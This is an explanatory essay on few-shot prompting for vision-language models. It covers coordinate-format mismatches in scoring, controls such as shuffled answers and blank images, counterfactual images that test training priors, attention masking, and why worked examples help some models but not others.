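Locations are easier to misread than counts, because the same two numbers can mean different places. *LookAnything* (2026), which tests whether models can tell where people in a picture are looking, documents the coordinate conventions of 33 models. All of them measure from the top-left corner of the image, but they differ in the order of the two numbers and their scale.

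| Models | Order | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5, 3.1 and 3.7 | y, then x | 0 to 1000 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | x, then y | Pixels |
| Qwen3-VL, InternVL3 and 3.5, GLM-5.3-Flash | x, then y | 0 to 1000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | x, then y | 0 to 999 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok-4.6 | No fixed convention in the official documentation | No fixed convention in the official documentation |

Google's sample code matches the Gemini row. In Google Cloud's *Bounding box detection*, the first number of a box is its top edge, and the code divides each number by 1,000 when converting it to pixels. Claude models return pixel coordinates. In *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, however, Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6's coordinates are relative to the resized image.

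A mismatch in coordinate format can cause a correct answer to be scored as a miss. Suppose a plot of 600 × 600 pixels has an outlier at pixel (450, 150), and the evaluation script reads x first on a scale of 0 to 1000. The correct answer is (750, 250). A model that puts y first writes (250, 750), which the script places at pixel (150, 450), 424 pixels from the outlier. A model that answers in pixels writes (450, 150), which the script places at pixel (270, 90), 190 pixels away. Both answers fail at a tolerance of 10 pixels, even though both models located the outlier exactly.

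If a model always reversed the order of x and y, only points whose x and y positions differ by 7 pixels or less would pass, about 2% of randomly placed points. But using a scale of 0 to 999 instead of 0 to 1000 shifts a point by less than one pixel. Charts add another source of error, because y-axis values usually increase upwards while image y-coordinates increase downwards.

One example with a known position could show the model which coordinate convention to use, which could raise its score from almost nothing to its true level. Better instructions can have the same effect. Shi and colleagues asked Gemini 4 to find symbols in architectural drawings and give their positions in pixels. It mixed pixels with the 0-to-1000 scale, and 14 of its 94 answers contained numbers above 1000. Under the most favourable of three rules for reading the answers, recall was 0.53 on one set of drawings and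 0.35 on another. When they changed the two sentences about coordinates to ask for the 0-to-1000 scale, recall rose to 0.85 and 0.50.

That is a gain of up to 32 points with no examples. *LookAnything* avoids the problem by asking each model to answer in its own convention and then converting the answers.

Palmeiro and colleagues asked every model for x first, although Gemini models usually give y first. Reversed coordinates may have lowered the Gemini models' zero-shot scores, but they can't explain the general improvement, because OpenAI's models gained as much. Recall for locating cluster centres rose from 2.3% to 20.3% for GPT-4.1 and from 3.0% to 17.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

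Sometimes the coordinate convention explains almost none of a model's poor zero-shot score. *Think Before You Locate* (2026) tested Qwen3.5 on 9,630 questions about medical images. The questions didn't specify a coordinate scale, so the paper scored the model's boxes both as pixels and as values from 0 to 1000. The smallest version tested, when it reasoned first, had an average overlap with the true boxes of 4.52% under one reading and 4.55% under the other. The best zero-shot result from any version was 13.3%, against 72.6% for a model trained on the task. This check needs only the saved responses, so there is little reason to skip it.

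The choice of output format still matters when a prompt includes examples. *XRF-to-Optical Field-of-View Localization with Vision Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could find where a small X-ray map belonged in a larger optical image, with three worked examples in each prompt. It compared several ways of writing the position, and the same one gave the strongest result across three models.

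Examples also can't restore detail that the model never received. Shi and colleagues placed a single black dot in an image of 1600 × 1000 pixels and asked for its centre. GPT-5.4 was off by at most 1.4 pixels, but Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by 24 to 203 pixels, about the width of one token. By default, Flash receives about 258 tokens per image, roughly a 16 × 16 grid. On a 600-pixel plot, each square is 37.5 pixels wide. If a model could identify only the square containing an outlier and answered with the square's centre, it would be within 10 pixels of the outlier about 22% of the time.

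This estimate is close to the score of about 20% that Flash would have received on scatterplots with outliers if correct empty lists earned full marks. The match makes that reading of Flash's scores more plausible if the test used the same number of tokens.

### Shuffled answers and blank images

Rescoring can expose problems with format and coordinates, but researchers have to alter the examples to find out whether a model uses the connection between an example's image and its answer.

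| Altered examples | What they still supply | What they no longer supply |
|---|---|---|
| Format only: a different question about unrelated images, with answers in the required form | Format | Definition, range, relevant images |
| Shuffled answers: each image gets another example's answer | Format, range, relevant images | Correct pairs of image and answer |
| Images removed or blank: the answers stay | Format, range | Images and their link to the answers |

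The best-known test of this kind used text only. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested six language models, including GPT-3, on 26 datasets of multiple-choice questions and classification tasks, such as deciding whether a text is positive or negative. Each prompt normally had 16 examples. Replacing the correct answers in the examples with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, so most of the gain over zero-shot prompting remained.

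Other changes did more damage. Replacing the example texts with unrelated ones lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups Min and colleagues tried. When the models predicted the answer directly, replacing the possible answers with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points. Showing the texts without answers, or the answers without texts, was about as bad as giving no examples, or worse. The models could already recognise a positive review, and Min and colleagues concluded that the examples mainly showed them what kind of text to expect, which answers were available and how the two were laid out together.

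The rule has exceptions even for text. On one dataset of financial sentences, giving random answers in the examples lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points. Random answers are sometimes right by chance, and Min and colleagues also cite later work in which reversed answers, which are always wrong, hurt performance substantially.

At least one large multimodal model depends much more on correct pairs. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* reports a shuffling test on Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba. With 32 shuffled examples, the accuracy of the largest version, which has 235 billion weights, fell from 81.1% zero-shot to 57.5%. The version with 2 billion weights barely changed, from 63.7% to 63.4%. The large model must have been using the false pairs, because taking only the format and range from the examples would not explain such a large drop.

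If a model does better with correct example pairs than with shuffled ones, that doesn't show that correct examples improve its vision. The correct pairs may also teach it a definition, while the shuffled pairs may teach it a false one. For instance, if an example shows two clear clusters and gives the answer as five, the model may then apply an unusual definition of "cluster". Shuffling can therefore separate the effects of format and answer range from the other explanations, but it can't separate a better definition from better perception. Giving the model a written definition is a more useful control for that.

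Examples seem to teach a model the required format even when the inputs aren't paired with their correct answers. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) tested two models that take audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4-Multimodal. Shuffling the answers among the example recordings didn't change how well the models followed the format. It made speech recognition noticeably worse but left emotion recognition about the same.

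Removing the images from the examples has given conflicting results. *What do vision-language models see in the context?* (dos Santos, Colombini and Avila, 2025) tested seven open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on image captioning. Replacing the example images with black ones while keeping the captions left most models doing about as well as before. Deleting the images made the base version of Idefics2 much worse but improved the LLaVA models. Idefics2 may have done worse because the prompt no longer alternated between images and text, as the model's training data did and as the prompts with black images still did.

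These results probably don't carry over to counting. Dos Santos and colleagues chose examples whose images resembled the test image, so the captions alone were close to the right answer. But the number of clusters in one plot is a poor guide to the number in the next.

In the Qwen3-VL work, which includes counting, examples with blank images lowered accuracy below the zero-shot level on all three tasks, so the extra length of the prompt can't explain the gain from normal examples. But a blank image with the answer "5" is also a false example, and part of the drop may come from that contradiction. Counting examples from a different set of images kept part of the gain and transferred better than examples about colour or shape. Something specific to counting evidently helped, perhaps the definition, the range or a better way of looking at the image.

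### Dividing a 30-point gain

In a hypothetical test, a model counts the outliers in each of 200 scatterplots. It gets 50% right without examples and 80% right with six. An evaluator then runs the same plots under more conditions to separate the causes of the gain.

| Condition (invented figures) | Correct plots | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No examples, strict scoring | 100 | 50% |
| The same responses, lenient scoring | 118 | 59% |
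| No examples, written definition of an outlier, lenient scoring | 148 | 74% |
| The same prompt with the range "zero to five" added | 148 | 74% |
| The same prompt with six examples added | 160 | 80% |

Lenient scoring recovers 9 points that the model had lost to format. The definition adds 15, and the range adds nothing. Better perception could have contributed at most the last 6 points, and some of those may come from something the written definition failed to convey, such as how far from a cluster a point must be.

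Those 6 points, a net gain of 12 plots, are also the least certain. If the examples corrected the model's answers on 21 plots and made them wrong on 9, the 95% margin of error would be about 11 plots either way. The evaluator would need more plots to be confident that perception had improved.

How the gain is divided also depends on the order of the steps. If the evaluator had added the definition first, under strict scoring, and accuracy had risen to 62%, the definition would account for 12 points of the gain, and lenient scoring would add the other 12 to reach the same 74%. The order matters because some responses had both a wrong count and a wrong format, so correcting only one would not have made them right. Publishing the score for every condition is therefore better than publishing a single breakdown of the gain.

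## Can examples make a model report what it sees instead of what it expects?

Many models answer "two" when shown an image of a three-legged peacock and asked how many legs it has. Researchers call the expectation learned in training a training prior, and an image edited to make the expected answer wrong a counterfactual image. The model may be unable to count the legs, or it may be able to count them but recall the usual number instead. In the second case, worked examples might get it to count the legs in the image.

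The most thorough test of this idea is *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, by Kun Wang and colleagues at Princeton University. With 16 examples, their largest model's accuracy rose by 27.2 points on counterfactual images but only 2.9 points on images where the expected answer was right.

### The pull of the expected answer

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested five models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on images of birds with three legs and mammals with five. The models counted the legs correctly 2.12% of the time on average, and 94.14% of their wrong answers were the animal's usual number of legs.

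Newer models still often report the usual number of parts instead of the number shown. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid et al., 2026) tested 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, on 554 pairs of images that differ only in the number of some part, such as ears or wheels. The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the normal images and 49.5% on the counterfactual ones, where a part was missing or added. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%. In 77% of their errors on counterfactual images, the models gave the usual number. They gave it much more often when a part was missing (64% to 67% of answers) than when there was an extra one (22% to 36%).

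There is good evidence that the models' internal vectors encode the unusual number of legs. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of one small model's vision encoder, and it distinguished four-legged from five-legged animals with 95.26% accuracy. The complete model scored 49.71%, no better than chance. Expectation can't fully explain this gap, because on plain rectangles, where no particular number is usual, the classifier scored 99.42% and the complete model only 65.52%.

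In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder to redraw images from the vectors in a model's last layer. The decoder was trained only on ordinary images, so it was unlikely to draw an extra leg unless the vectors recorded one. For three small models that almost always answered incorrectly when asked how many legs the animals had, the redrawn animals kept the unusual number of legs in 93.4% to 97.8% of cases. This shows that the information survives inside the model, but not that the model can reliably turn it into a number.

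Models also sometimes report what they see when asked what is usually true. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) tested this by asking five models for general knowledge while showing them counterfactual images. Their accuracy was 86% to 96% when the image agreed with that knowledge, but fell to between 17.7% and 55.7% when it didn't, because they answered from the image. For example, when Li and colleagues show a model a watermelon with a red rind and tell it to ignore the image and give the rind's usual colour, it answers red.

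Whether a model reports what it sees or what it expects depends partly on the task. Without examples, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL named the colour of a counterfactual animal correctly 70.0% of the time in the Princeton test, but counted a counterfactual animal's legs correctly only 4.2% of the time. This may be because colour is visible at a glance, while counting takes several steps.

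### A choice between recalling and counting

Wang and colleagues describe the effect of examples with a formula. If I is the image, T the question, R an answer and D the set of worked examples, then

P(R | I, T, D) = Σₛ P(R | I, T, s) × P(s | I, T, D).

Each s is a way of solving the task, such as recalling the usual number of legs or counting the visible ones. The first factor is the chance that s produces answer R. The second is the weight the model gives to s, and it is the only factor the examples can change.

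Here is the calculation for the three-legged peacock, with invented numbers.

| Way of answering | Chance of "3" | Chance of "2" | Weight without examples | Weight with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall the usual number | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Count the visible legs | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Without examples, the chance of the correct answer, "3", is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.85, or about 10%, and the chance of "2" is about 88%. With examples, the chance of "3" rises to 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.85, or about 68%, because the model counts 80% of the time instead of 10%. Its accuracy when it counts is still 85%.

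The same shift makes the model slightly less accurate on an ordinary peacock. Recalling gives the right answer 97% of the time, while counting gives it 85% of the time, assuming counting is equally reliable on two legs. The overall chance of a right answer therefore falls from about 96% to 87%.

The shift helps much less if the model counts badly. If it had a 30% chance of counting three legs correctly, the examples would raise its accuracy on the three-legged peacock to only 24%.

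The idea comes from *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021), which studied text and treated a prompt as evidence about a hidden "concept", such as the pattern linking a person's name to a nationality. A model that follows Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each concept by the probability of the examples under that concept. Suppose the model starts with a weight of 0.1 on counting legs and 0.9 on recalling the usual number, and the first example is a five-legged dog with the answer "5". If counting would produce that answer with probability 0.85 and recalling with probability 0.02, the odds of counting to recalling go from 1:9 to 42.5:9, and the weight of counting rises to about 0.83. A two-legged parrot with the answer "2" would change the weights very little, because counting and recalling would both be likely to produce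 that answer.

With these numbers, a single counterfactual example would be nearly enough. Real models respond more slowly, and the larger Qwen3-VL models were still improving between 16 and 32 examples. The formula is therefore better treated as an illustration of what examples do than as a measured mechanism. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy and attention, but not the weights.

Xie and colleagues proved that, with enough examples, their idealised model makes the best possible predictions. The proof assumes that the training text comes from a simple random process governed by hidden concepts, that the right concept is among them, and that it is distinct enough from the others. It therefore applies to examples that help a model select something it has already learned, and doesn't show that examples can teach it something new. In experiments on artificial text, the researchers also found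 cases where a model did better with no examples than with some.

### The Princeton test

Wang and colleagues tested models on five tasks: counting an animal's legs, naming its colour, naming the shape of a traffic sign, giving the direction an object faces, and describing where one object is relative to another. The main test has 510 counterfactual images and 650 "real" ones, on which the usual answer is correct. Google's Gemini generated or redrew both kinds, so a model couldn't tell them apart by style alone. Two people labelled each image without knowing the intended answer, and the team kept an image only if both chose that answer. For the counting task, 36.4% of the edited animals passed, compared with about 90% of the edited colours and signs.

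Besides balancing the answers, the team mixed real and counterfactual images in each set of examples where possible. Mixing them is an important control because a model that learned to avoid the usual answer without looking would fail on the real images.

For the two largest Qwen3-VL models, examples raised accuracy much more on counterfactual images than on the others in every task. If examples mainly taught the answer format, accuracy should have risen about equally on both kinds of image. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, from no examples to 16.

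| Task | Counterfactual, 32B | Counterfactual, 235B | Real, 32B | Real, 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting legs | +32.6 | +29.4 | −7.0 | −6.3 |
| Colour | +15.3 | +18.9 | −3.8 | +2.3 |
| Shape | +12.3 | +15.6 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Direction | +21.0 | +39.8 | −0.5 | +3.0 |
| Spatial relation | +5.2 | +12.3 | −0.2 | +2.9 |

The loss on real animals in the counting task fits the peacock calculation, since the models replaced a reliable shortcut with less reliable counting. A lack of room to improve doesn't explain the small changes on real images, at least for the 32B model. Its accuracy on them was 86.9% without examples, so it could have gained about 13 points, but it lost 1.6 with examples.

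The large gains on the direction task are weaker evidence than they appear. All its counterfactual objects face up or down, and none of the real ones do, so the gains may come from models becoming more likely to give those two rare answers.

Examples also helped when the prompt stated an expectation. Without examples, adding a sentence such as "Dogs typically have 4 legs" before the question lowered the 32B model's counting accuracy from 33.0% to 28.9%. With 16 examples, the model reached 51.0% with the added sentence, close to the 53.7% it reached without it.

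A written instruction is simpler to add than examples, but it seems to help less. Alzahrani and colleagues told models that some images were altered and to count only what they saw. Average accuracy on counterfactual images rose by 4.3 points, to 53.8%. The comparison with examples is indirect because the images and most of the models were different. The Princeton controls don't include such an instruction, so some of the gain from examples in that study could come from clarifying that the question is about this picture, not the species.

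### How large is the gain in other models?

The reported averages for five model families range from 9.7 to 30.3 points, but some don't match the results for individual tasks. The last column below shows the average gain across the five tasks, weighted by the number of images.

| Model | Reported accuracy, no examples | Reported accuracy, 16 examples | Reported gain | Gain calculated from the tasks |
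|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 69.9% | 79.6% | +9.7 | +10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 49.1% | 64.7% | +15.5 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 44.1% | 74.5% | +30.3 | +19.6 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 52.4% | 70.6% | +18.3 | +3.2 |
| Gemma-4 31B | 75.2% | 86.6% | +11.5 | +11.1 |

The reported average gains of 18.3 points for InternVL3.5 and 15.5 for Qwen2.5-VL can't be right, because the models' largest gains on any task are 6.2 and 4.4 points. For both models, the reported accuracy with examples matches the task results, so the error is probably in the figures without examples. All five families still improve on average, but two improve only slightly.

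The Qwen3-VL results contain smaller discrepancies. For instance, the 32B model's gain on counterfactual colours is listed as 15.3 points in one place and 26.7 in another. The 235B model's reported average gain on counterfactual images is 27.2 points, but averaging across the tasks, weighted by the number of images, gives 22.6. The pattern of larger gains on counterfactual images is more reliable than any single figure.

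Results on plain shapes help show which gains come from overcoming an expectation. Without examples, Qwen3-VL 32B counted up to eight circles with 93.8% accuracy, and examples raised this only to 95.5%. Its 20.7-point gain on animals therefore probably comes from relying less on the usual number. Gemma-4 31B gained 34.4 points on animals, but it also gained 29.4 on circles, where there was no expectation to overcome. Examples raised Qwen3.5 27B's accuracy at identifying which way a plain object faces from 15.0% to 99.9%. Its score without examples was slightly below the 16.7% expected from guessing, so it had probably misinterpreted the question.

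### Small models can get much worse

Examples made some of the smaller models much less accurate. Qwen3.5 4B counted circles correctly 95.0% of the time without examples and 23.3% with 16. Its accuracy at naming the colours of plain shapes fell from 100% to 58.2%. Qwen2.5-VL 3B's accuracy at counting circles fell from 87.5% to 26.7%.

The drop in accuracy depended heavily on which examples the model saw. Across the ten sets, the standard deviation of Qwen3.5 4B's accuracy was 33.5 points for circles and 45.0 for colours. Accuracy on colours averaged 58.2%, and a standard deviation of 45 points is close to the largest possible for that average, so the model must have done nearly perfectly with some sets and failed almost completely with others.

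Wang and colleagues suggest that the prompts may have been too long, since 16 or 32 examples can take more than 100,000 tokens. That seems inconsistent with their image sizes, because an image takes up 256 tokens in Qwen3-VL, so 33 images would need only about 8,400. Other explanations for such uneven effects involve a model's training and size.

The larger models varied less, but still enough to matter. Across ten sets of 16 examples, Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy at counting legs averaged 53.7%, with a standard deviation of 14.6 points. Its average gain of 20.7 points is too large to be luck, because the standard error is about 4.6 points. But a test with only one set could easily have found a gain half as large.

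### What attention and masking can prove

Wang and colleagues examined which parts of the image the model used, to find out how examples change its answer. They first translated each image token's internal vector into the words it most resembled. In the picture of the three-legged peacock, some tokens translate to "peacock", which points to the expected answer, and others to "leg", which points to the answer visible in the image.

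They then compared attention to the two groups of tokens with no examples and with 16. Attention weights set how much each token contributes when the model produces its answer. In all four models they examined, attention moved away from tokens like "peacock" and towards tokens like "leg". In Qwen3-VL 32B, average attention per token fell by 0.0029 in the first group and rose by 0.0012 in the second. These changes are sizeable, since each of the 256 tokens would get 0.0039 if attention were spread evenly. But they only show that attention and accuracy changed together, and the change in attention could be a by-product.

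Masking is a stronger test because it changes what the model can attend to. The team gave no examples and blocked the model from attending to the "peacock" tokens while it answered. As a control, they masked the same number of randomly chosen tokens from neither group. These are the results for counting legs.

| Model | No examples | Random tokens hidden | "Peacock" tokens hidden | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
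| Qwen3-VL 32B | 32.1% | 28.2% | 46.3% | 54.4% |
| Gemma-4 31B | 40.9% | 36.5% | 58.8% | 73.9% |

Masking information about the animal's identity made the models count better, so this information must have caused some of their errors. The models could therefore count some of these legs correctly without examples. But this doesn't prove that examples work in the same way. On colours, masking raised Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy to 95.3%, slightly above the 92.2% it reached with examples, while on leg counts examples did clearly better than masking.

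The team also hid the "leg" tokens while keeping the 16 examples, and Qwen3-VL's accuracy fell from 54.4% to 24.3%. The improved answers evidently depend on the visible legs, but hiding the legs would hurt any method of counting them. A more decisive test would keep the examples, force attention back to its earlier pattern and check whether the gain disappears.

Alzahrani and colleagues took the opposite approach and strengthened attention to the parts to be counted. This raised accuracy on counterfactual images by an average of only 3.3 points across 14 open models, even with the best of 12 settings chosen for each model. Directing a model's attention to the right place evidently fixes only some of its errors.

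### Do examples select an ability or create one?

Wang and colleagues conclude that examples help a model use an ability it already has but don't reliably strengthen a weak one. Even with 16 examples, Qwen3-VL 32B counted the legs of counterfactual animals correctly only 35.8% of the time, compared with 70.1% for Gemma-4 31B. Examples also helped less for animals with four or five legs than for those with fewer.

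They tested this limit with 450 images of plain shapes, 50 for each number from 8 to 16. The images contain no familiar object that would suggest an answer, so a model has to count. Examples didn't reliably help, and accuracy fell below the zero-shot level for some numbers, including 10 and 15. With only 50 images per number, a single drop could be chance, but if the examples had taught the model to count, accuracy should have risen across the range.

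An earlier result from Vo and colleagues fits the same view. They showed two models a four-legged animal and a five-legged animal before asking about a new one. In another condition, they also described the examples' leg counts as verified and hinted that the new animal had an unusual number of legs.

| Condition | GPT-4.1 correct | GPT-4.1 gave usual number | o4-mini correct | o4-mini gave usual number |
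|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 9.52% | 79.67% | 0.18% | 97.25% |
| Two examples | 25.27% | 70.70% | 1.84% | 80.51% |
| Two examples, "verified" counts and a hint | 60.81% | 30.40% | 8.30% | 13.04% |

With the hint, o4-mini mostly stopped giving the usual number, but about 79% of its answers were wrong in some other way. Weakening its expectation was not enough to make it count. It also sometimes treated the counts in the examples as unreliable.

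GPT-4.1's score with the hint is hard to interpret because every altered animal in this test has exactly one extra leg. A model could get full marks by adding one to the usual number without looking at the image. The Princeton test avoids this by using animals with one to five legs and including ordinary ones.

Wang and colleagues cite this earlier work as finding little benefit from examples, which they attribute to the small number of examples and the lack of variety in the examples' answers. That may be true for o4-mini, but two examples more than doubled GPT-4.1's accuracy.

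The claim that examples only select an ability the model already has can be circular. If examples help, one can say the ability was already there, and if they don't, that it was missing. Avoiding this requires evidence of the ability that doesn't depend on examples. Masking and Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy on circles both provide some.

A failure with examples is weaker evidence that an ability is missing. The examples in these tests give only the right number, not the steps to reach it. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-6.1 can list every shape correctly and still get the total wrong. Examples that show each counting step might help where totals alone do not.

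### Plots that contradict expectations

Charts can also suggest an answer before the model looks at the data. Couch and Altman (2025), in *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see*, introduced bluffbench, a test in which a model plots a dataset and describes the result. For 11 of the plots, they secretly altered well-known datasets. In one, they reversed the cars' horsepower values, so that more powerful cars appeared to use less fuel. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all still said that fuel efficiency fell as horsepower rose. Another 13 plots used invented data with variable names that suggested a relationship, such as study hours and exam scores, and the models did better on these.

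In *LLMs interpret plots well, until expectations interfere*, Altman and Couch (2026) then checked whether newer models could read plots that suggested no particular answer. With column names such as "x" and "y", GPT-5.2 described 100% of the plots correctly, Claude Opus 4.5 92% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. But when a famous diamond dataset was altered so that larger stones cost less, none of the models ever reported that pattern.

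Altman and Couch tried several remedies:

- asking the model to write a memo about the visual pattern before interpreting it;
- giving Claude Opus 4.5 a budget for extended reasoning as well as the memo;
- having a second copy of the model, with no access to the conversation, describe the plot first;
- starting the model's reply with that description.

None of these improved the models' own interpretations of the altered famous datasets, though the memo raised accuracy on the invented ones to 92%. The second copy's descriptions were fairly accurate, but the first copy usually questioned them or didn't use them, even when its own reply began with them. As with the peacock, the model could extract the right information and still give the expected answer.

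The remedies bluffbench describes don't include worked examples, so it doesn't show whether examples would have helped. A fair test would need example conversations in which some plots contradict expectations and others don't. Otherwise a model could learn to report a surprise every time.

Newer models have overcome most of the problem without examples. In *LLMs are getting much better at interpreting counterintuitive plots* (Couch and Altman, 2026), the best score on the altered famous datasets rose from 9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 33% for GPT-5.2 and 73% for Claude Fable 5. Couch and Altman were concerned that newer models might have seen the test in training, but in July 2026 Posit found that the same kind of trick also no longer fooled current models in longer, more realistic conversations.

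The low scores on bluffbench's successor, bluffbench2, seem to have a different cause. Posit attributes them to the models' limited vision rather than to a failure to report what they see. If that is right, examples that only tell a model to trust the image would do little to raise those scores.

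## Why do the same examples help one model and not another?

The same six plots, given as worked examples, doubled GPT-4o's accuracy at counting clusters but did not improve GPT-4.1 nano's. Examples may fail to help a model because it cannot detect the visual features the examples illustrate, because it already learned what they show during training, or because it infers a rule from them but fails to apply it to the new image. Each explanation has some evidence, mostly from tests on photographs and simple shapes rather than charts.

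### A missing ability

If a model can't see a feature, showing it examples of that feature shouldn't help. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) explains a failure of few-shot prompting this way. The paper tested whether models could tell if two circles touched or overlapped. The pairs ranged from an overlap of a quarter of a diameter to a gap of half a diameter, and the narrowest gaps were less than three pixels wide. It then tried adding two example images with answers, or asking the model to describe the image before answering.

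| Prompt | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 91.7% | 72.7% |
| Description first | 90.5% | 65.6% |
| Two examples | 77.9% | 68.0% |

The researchers suggest that the models could already interpret the question but couldn't perceive the images well enough to answer it. That would explain why examples had no effect, but not why Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell by 14 points. Without examples, it answered more than 90% of the questions correctly, so it could evidently detect most of the gaps, and the examples interfered with that ability.

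GPT-4o's drop is less certain. The same work reports GPT-4o's accuracy on the circles without examples as 72.7%, 75.9% and 76.1% in different comparisons, so a change of 4.7 points isn't far outside the normal variation.

The examples may have changed how often the models gave each answer rather than how well they perceived the circles. "No" is correct at 11 of the 16 distances for the overlapping question and at 10 of the 16 for the touching question, so a model that always said "No" would score about 66%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to say "No" when the circles were close, which raises its score on this test. If one of the two examples had the answer "Yes", it may have made the model say "Yes" more often. Separate scores for circles that touch and circles that don't would show whether this happened.

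Fine-tuning gives somewhat better evidence of a real limit. The researchers trained Bunny, an open model built on the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, on 10,000 to 100,000 images of circles with answers. Its accuracy on overlapping rose from 17.1% to 36.8% with 10,000 images, but more images made it worse, and after training on 50,000 it gave no answers. Even the best version had mostly learned to say "Yes", since it was right on every overlapping pair but on at most 39% of pairs at any distance with a gap. If fine-tuning on thousands of examples couldn't teach the model to detect a gap, two examples in a prompt probably wouldn't either. However, a fine-tuning run can fail because of its setup, and Bunny was much weaker than the two commercial models to begin with.

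Newer models see simple shapes far better than older ones. GPT-6.1 listed every shape in some of Shi and colleagues' crowded scenes, and in the Princeton test Qwen3-VL 32B usually counted circles correctly without examples when there were eight or fewer. Poor vision therefore explains fewer failures than it did in 2024, but examples still didn't reliably help Qwen3-VL count larger numbers of shapes.

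Nor is poor vision a good explanation for GPT-4.1 nano, which counted clusters better than GPT-4o when neither had examples.

### Instruction tuning

Developers usually train a model first on large amounts of text and images, and then on requests paired with good responses, a stage called instruction tuning. An instruction-tuned model can already answer questions, so examples may help it less.

Dogan and colleagues tested 26 open models with up to 9 billion weights, 23 of which were instruction-tuned. Two of their tasks, counting objects in photographs and judging their relative positions, are close to pure perception, and each has 500 questions. The table shows the average change in accuracy from no examples to four randomly chosen ones.

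| Models | Counting | Spatial relations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 without instruction tuning | +20.1 points | +30.2 points |
| With instruction tuning (22 for counting, 23 for relations) | −0.9 points | −0.6 points |

On each task, only ten of the tuned models improved.

Much of the gain for the untuned models probably came from learning the answer format. In a third task, the model has to choose which of two captions matches the action in an image, so random guessing would score 50%. The untuned version of Qwen2-VL 7B scored 10.4% without examples and 94.4% with four. Poor action recognition can't explain a score so far below chance, so most of its zero-shot responses must have been unusable.

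Four examples improved this model about as much as instruction tuning did. Averaged over all nine tasks, the untuned version's score rose from 36.2% without examples to 79.1% with four, while the tuned version's rose from 76.0% to 80.2%.

But instruction tuning can't explain why GPT-4o gained from examples when GPT-4.1 nano didn't, because both models are instruction-tuned. Dogan and colleagues' results also vary widely among instruction-tuned models.

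| Tuned model | Counting, no examples | Counting, four | Relations, no examples | Relations, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 8B Instruct | 63.4% | 71.0% | 62.0% | 68.4% |
| InternVL3 8B | 71.0% | 74.6% | 74.2% | 71.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 74.0% | 75.6% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| InternVL2.5 8B MPO | 76.8% | 72.2% | 73.6% | 72.4% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 64.2% | 54.2% | 66.4% | 57.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave 7B | 72.0% | 63.0% | 61.4% | 49.0% |

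With 500 questions, each score has a margin of error of about four points. Qwen2.5-VL's small gains could be due to chance, but the losses for Phi-4 and LLaVA are too large for that.

LLaVA's result is surprising because its developers designed this version for prompts with several images. Experience with such prompts evidently isn't enough. Comparing two photographs, for instance, is a different task from treating one as a solved example and answering a question about the other.

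The two versions of InternVL3 8B suggest that examples can make up for differences in training. Across all nine tasks, four examples raised the Instruct version from 72.6% to 79.9%, closing most of its gap with the other version, which stayed close to 82.6%.

The scoring method can also hide an effect. Dogan and colleagues read each model's replies and also checked which of the possible answers the model gave the highest probability. With examples, Idefics2 8B scored above 90% on commonsense questions by the second method, but the accuracy of its written replies rose only from 58.4% to 64.0%. So a model may learn more from examples than its replies show, or the examples may have made certain answers more probable regardless of the image.

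The small average effect on tuned models is consistent with the large gains on scatterplots. Dogan and colleagues asked multiple-choice questions about familiar objects, so the task was already clear, whereas the scatterplot prompts didn't define a cluster. Examples can help even a well-tuned model when the prompt leaves part of the task undefined.

### A rule that doesn't reach the new image

A model might also understand the examples and still not use them. Yu Wang and Sharon Li studied this in *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?*, using the same odd-one-out problems in words and in pictures. Only the examples show whether to name the odd shape or the odd colour. Without them, even a model with perfect vision would have to guess, which is why the zero-shot scores are close to 50%.

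| Model | Words, no examples | Words, four | Pictures, no examples | Pictures, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 38.8% | 88.4% | 45.2% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 50.0% | 80.5% | 43.6% | 76.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 49.4% | 91.4% | 44.6% | 72.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 89.7% | 48.0% | 78.8% |

All four models learned from the pictures, but three of them gained much more from words. Qwen2.5-VL 32B gained about the same from both.

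Wang and Li looked for the cause in the models' attention. A model processes its prompt in a series of layers, and each layer updates the vector of every token. In the middle layers, the token for an example's answer, such as "gray", attends mainly to the odd object in that example's picture. The model therefore connects the answer to the right evidence, even when it then gets the new question wrong.

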